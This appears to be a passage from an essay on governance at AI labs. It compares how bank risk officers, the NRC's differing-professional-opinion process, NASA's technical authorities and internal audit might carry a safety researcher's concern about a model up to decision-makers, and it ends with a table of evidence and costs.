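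*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares large American banks by whether the risk officer reported to the board, the chief executive, or neither. The 85 banks in the sample lost 26 percent of their share value on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Other things equal, returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board than at banks with neither reporting line, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no clear difference.

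These effects are very large, but only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could have produced much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues also could not reliably rule out some other feature of those banks as the cause. Share prices measure what shareholders lose, while much of the harm from an AI model could fall on other people.

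A later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), found no measurable reduction in bank risk from appointing a risk officer. After the crisis, American law required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The study compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that had already complied, and banks just above the size limits with banks just below them. Risk fell after the law passed, but neither the committees nor the officers seemed to be the reason, and there was weak evidence that risk officers increased risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar result and attributed it to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible may feel free to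 be less careful afterwards.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see whether a bank had a risk officer, but not whether the officer had any power or reported directly to the board's committee. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure that power. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may give the officer little power.

None of these studies measured what employees told the risk officer, so they provide little evidence about soft information. Our researcher might find it easier to talk to an executive whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. He would have less reason to ignore her, but he might be no better at understanding her. If he works on the board's floor and sees her once a year, he may know as little about her as the distant officers at the Argentine bank knew about the loan officers whose grades they ignored. A lab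 would probably have to have some of his staff work among the testers, with him setting the staff's pay and promotions.

### Filing a dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs engineers to judge whether nuclear plants are safe. If one of them thinks the agency has reached the wrong conclusion, she can file a "differing professional opinion". NRC (2023) sets out the procedure in a directive to its staff:

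1. The engineer discusses the disagreement with her supervisor or other managers. This has no deadline, and nobody has to keep a record.
2. If the agency is still drafting its position, she can formally refuse to concur with the draft. A differing professional opinion is for positions that the agency has already adopted in a signed document.
3. A programme manager screens her filing and may look for an informal solution, usually by bringing her together with the manager who will decide. This should take no more than 10 business days after the screening. She chooses whether to withdraw the filing.
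4. If she doesn't withdraw it, a panel of experts who weren't involved in the issue reviews it. The manager who will decide has to consult her when setting up the panel, which then reports its conclusions and recommendations.
5. That manager, usually the head of an office or region or a deputy, makes the decision and gives her the reasons. The goal is to finish within 135 business days, or about six months.
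6. She can appeal to the agency's top executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.
7. If the decision calls for changes, the manager assigns the work, sets dates and has to tell her about delays.

An engineer can raise almost any technical, legal or policy disagreement related to the agency's mission without alleging that anybody broke a rule. The directive also allows working time to prepare the case, which removes part of the burden that would stop our researcher from investigating.

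In a lab with the same procedure, our researcher couldn't file a dissent saying only that the model seemed odd, because that doesn't contradict any position the company has taken. But if the company had signed a report calling the model safe, she could argue that the tests didn't justify that conclusion. Several experts would then have to spend weeks on the question. They might see what she sees in the transcripts, or find an innocent explanation that she would accept.

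Six months is long enough at an AI lab that a panel's report might concern a model nobody used any more. OpenAI, for example, published the system card for its GPT-6.2 models seven weeks after confirming that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Refusing to concur with a draft would be quicker than waiting for a panel. But *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that when the NRC reviewed its procedures in 2018, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection, and most labs would probably consider a launch date compelling.

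### What happened to the people who dissented

In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, eight thought the panel was knowledgeable and impartial, and seven said the process had improved the final decision (NRC, 2014). These results are encouraging, but the survey excluded anyone who had left the agency because of the experience.

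A later survey was much less favourable. Utility Dive reports that in 2016 every respondent who had used the process said they felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. The source is an internal NRC study of reprisals. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, requested the study in 2018. The agency withheld all of it in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), but he later obtained a copy.

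It isn't clear how many people responded in 2016. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* warns that "100 percent" could mean a single person, although more than one filer had privately told its author that they had reported bad consequences in the survey. The study has firmer figures for the whole staff. In 2015, 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Twenty percent had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view related to the agency's mission.

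Few NRC staff seem willing to use the process. The same group's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 percent said they would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. Some of the others may have preferred to talk to a manager, which the agency also encourages. But the group points out that the NRC has intervened at nuclear plants where a smaller share of workers feared retaliation.

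These surveys don't show how often a dissent changed a decision, or how often the dissenter was right. The number of filings doesn't show this either because, as Harrison notes, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Staff might file more because they trust the process more or because their managers have stopped listening.

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the NRC's two formal procedures. People who had filed dissents mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on the dissents were mostly concerned about the time the procedures took. The recommendation Harrison expected to help most was to bring in someone like an ombudsman to help people resolve disagreements and deal with bad experiences. Such a person might be especially useful to our researcher, who needs help putting her worry into words before she can file anything.

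The managers' complaint has had more influence recently. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, and improving the dissent procedures was still on the agenda. In March 2026 the NRC made the procedures much faster, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The change followed a law and a presidential order that pushed the agency to license reactors more efficiently. A faster procedure would suit an AI lab better, but the panel's value comes partly from the weeks its members spend on the problem.

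### NASA's separate engineers

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended that NASA set up an engineering authority with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. NASA now separates the managers who run a project from "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and crew health. The authorities work alongside the project but have their own funding and reporting line to the top of the agency. This arrangement is one way to give independent staff the familiarity with a project that a distant risk officer lacks.

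Under NASA's rules, a person who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent if she thinks the matter is important enough for senior managers to review. If she dissents, she and the people she disagrees with write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendations. They take the paper to the next level of both the project and the technical authority. She can keep appealing, as far as NASA's administrator.

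The joint paper makes filtering harder because the researcher's own account of the problem goes up with the manager's. It would have suited Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, but it is less suitable when the researcher can't yet say what she thinks is wrong. Her half would be short and could look weak next to a page of test results.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off part of its fuel tank. They put their objections in writing. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to them and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, partly because the astronauts could take shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came back safely.

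That doesn't show that Griffin was right, since a shuttle could survive a risky launch. But the disagreement reached the person who had to decide, and he gave his reasons. It also led people to discuss what the crew would do if the objectors were right, and an AI lab could do the same when it overrules somebody. However, the objectors were two of the most senior people at NASA, so we can't tell much from the case about what would happen to a junior engineer with a bad feeling. Harrison found that NASA had no measure of how well its dissent process worked, apart from questions in its safety culture surveys.

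### Internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies set up a team that reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's risk management works. Many large companies already have such a team. Usually, the staff who build a product manage its risks, a separate risk or compliance department supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both.

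Schuett thinks internal auditors could find weak practices that managers have missed or would rather not mention, and give the board a more accurate picture of the risks. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors. An internal auditor could have given OpenAI's old board the independent information about safety processes that Toner said it lacked.

The auditors could help our researcher most by comparing documents. They could ask her team what had worried it before a launch, then read the team lead's summary, the safety executive's report and the file that the release committee saw. If her worry was in the team's answers but missing from the committee's file, the auditors could tell the board where it had disappeared, even if they didn't know whether the model was dangerous. This is a more direct check for filtering than any of the other structures provides.

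Schuett recognises several objections to audits. They take up the time of busy people. Senior managers may capture the auditors, for example by influencing their budgets and careers, until the auditors look only where it is convenient. The quality of an audit also depends on the auditors, who may not recognise a bad practice in a field that has not agreed on good ones.

Another problem is that auditors rely heavily on records. A lab that expects an audit may ask its staff to write more down, which would preserve some worries but could also encourage people to record only what they can defend. Audits also usually come too late to affect the launch in question. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab, like METR's team at Anthropic, can do some of the same checking and are harder for managers to capture. But they leave when the agreement ends, and a board may want someone who will stay longer.

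### Comparing the structures

A lab could adopt several of these structures so that a concern that fails on one route can succeed on another. By the reasoning in Sah and Stiglitz's model, if three independent routes each work 40 percent of the time, at least one would work 78 percent of the time. But the routes may all fail for the same reason. A dissent panel, an auditor and a risk officer might each ask our researcher what she is claiming, and if she can't answer, having all three won't help her much. She would get more from a day's pause and a colleague willing to read the transcripts with her, because neither requires her to state a claim first.

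In the table, "analogy" marks evidence from banks, government agencies or other companies, and "inference" marks evidence from theory or argument. Only the entries marked "lab" are based on events at an AI company.

| Structure | What it repairs | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people who can each pass a concern on | One manager can drop it | Inference: Sah and Stiglitz's model | Many more false alarms |
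| Power to pause | People don't investigate because nobody would act | Inference: Stein's model. Lab: OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run, so the power isn't enough by itself | Lost time, and pressure on those who use it |
| Direct contact with decision-makers | Meaning gets lost in a written summary | Analogy: bank studies of distance and familiarity. Lab: testers' doubts about GPT-4o arrived and lost to the numbers | Executives' time, and weaker middle managers |
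| Risk officer who reports to the board | The people who decide gain from launching | Analogy: mixed results from American banks | An officer too far away to understand the concern |
| Formal dissent | A manager can stop a clear objection | Analogy: NRC surveys and one NASA launch | Months of work, and possibly a career |
| Internal audit | The board can't see what managers filtered out | Inference: Schuett's argument | Paperwork, capture by managers, and late results |
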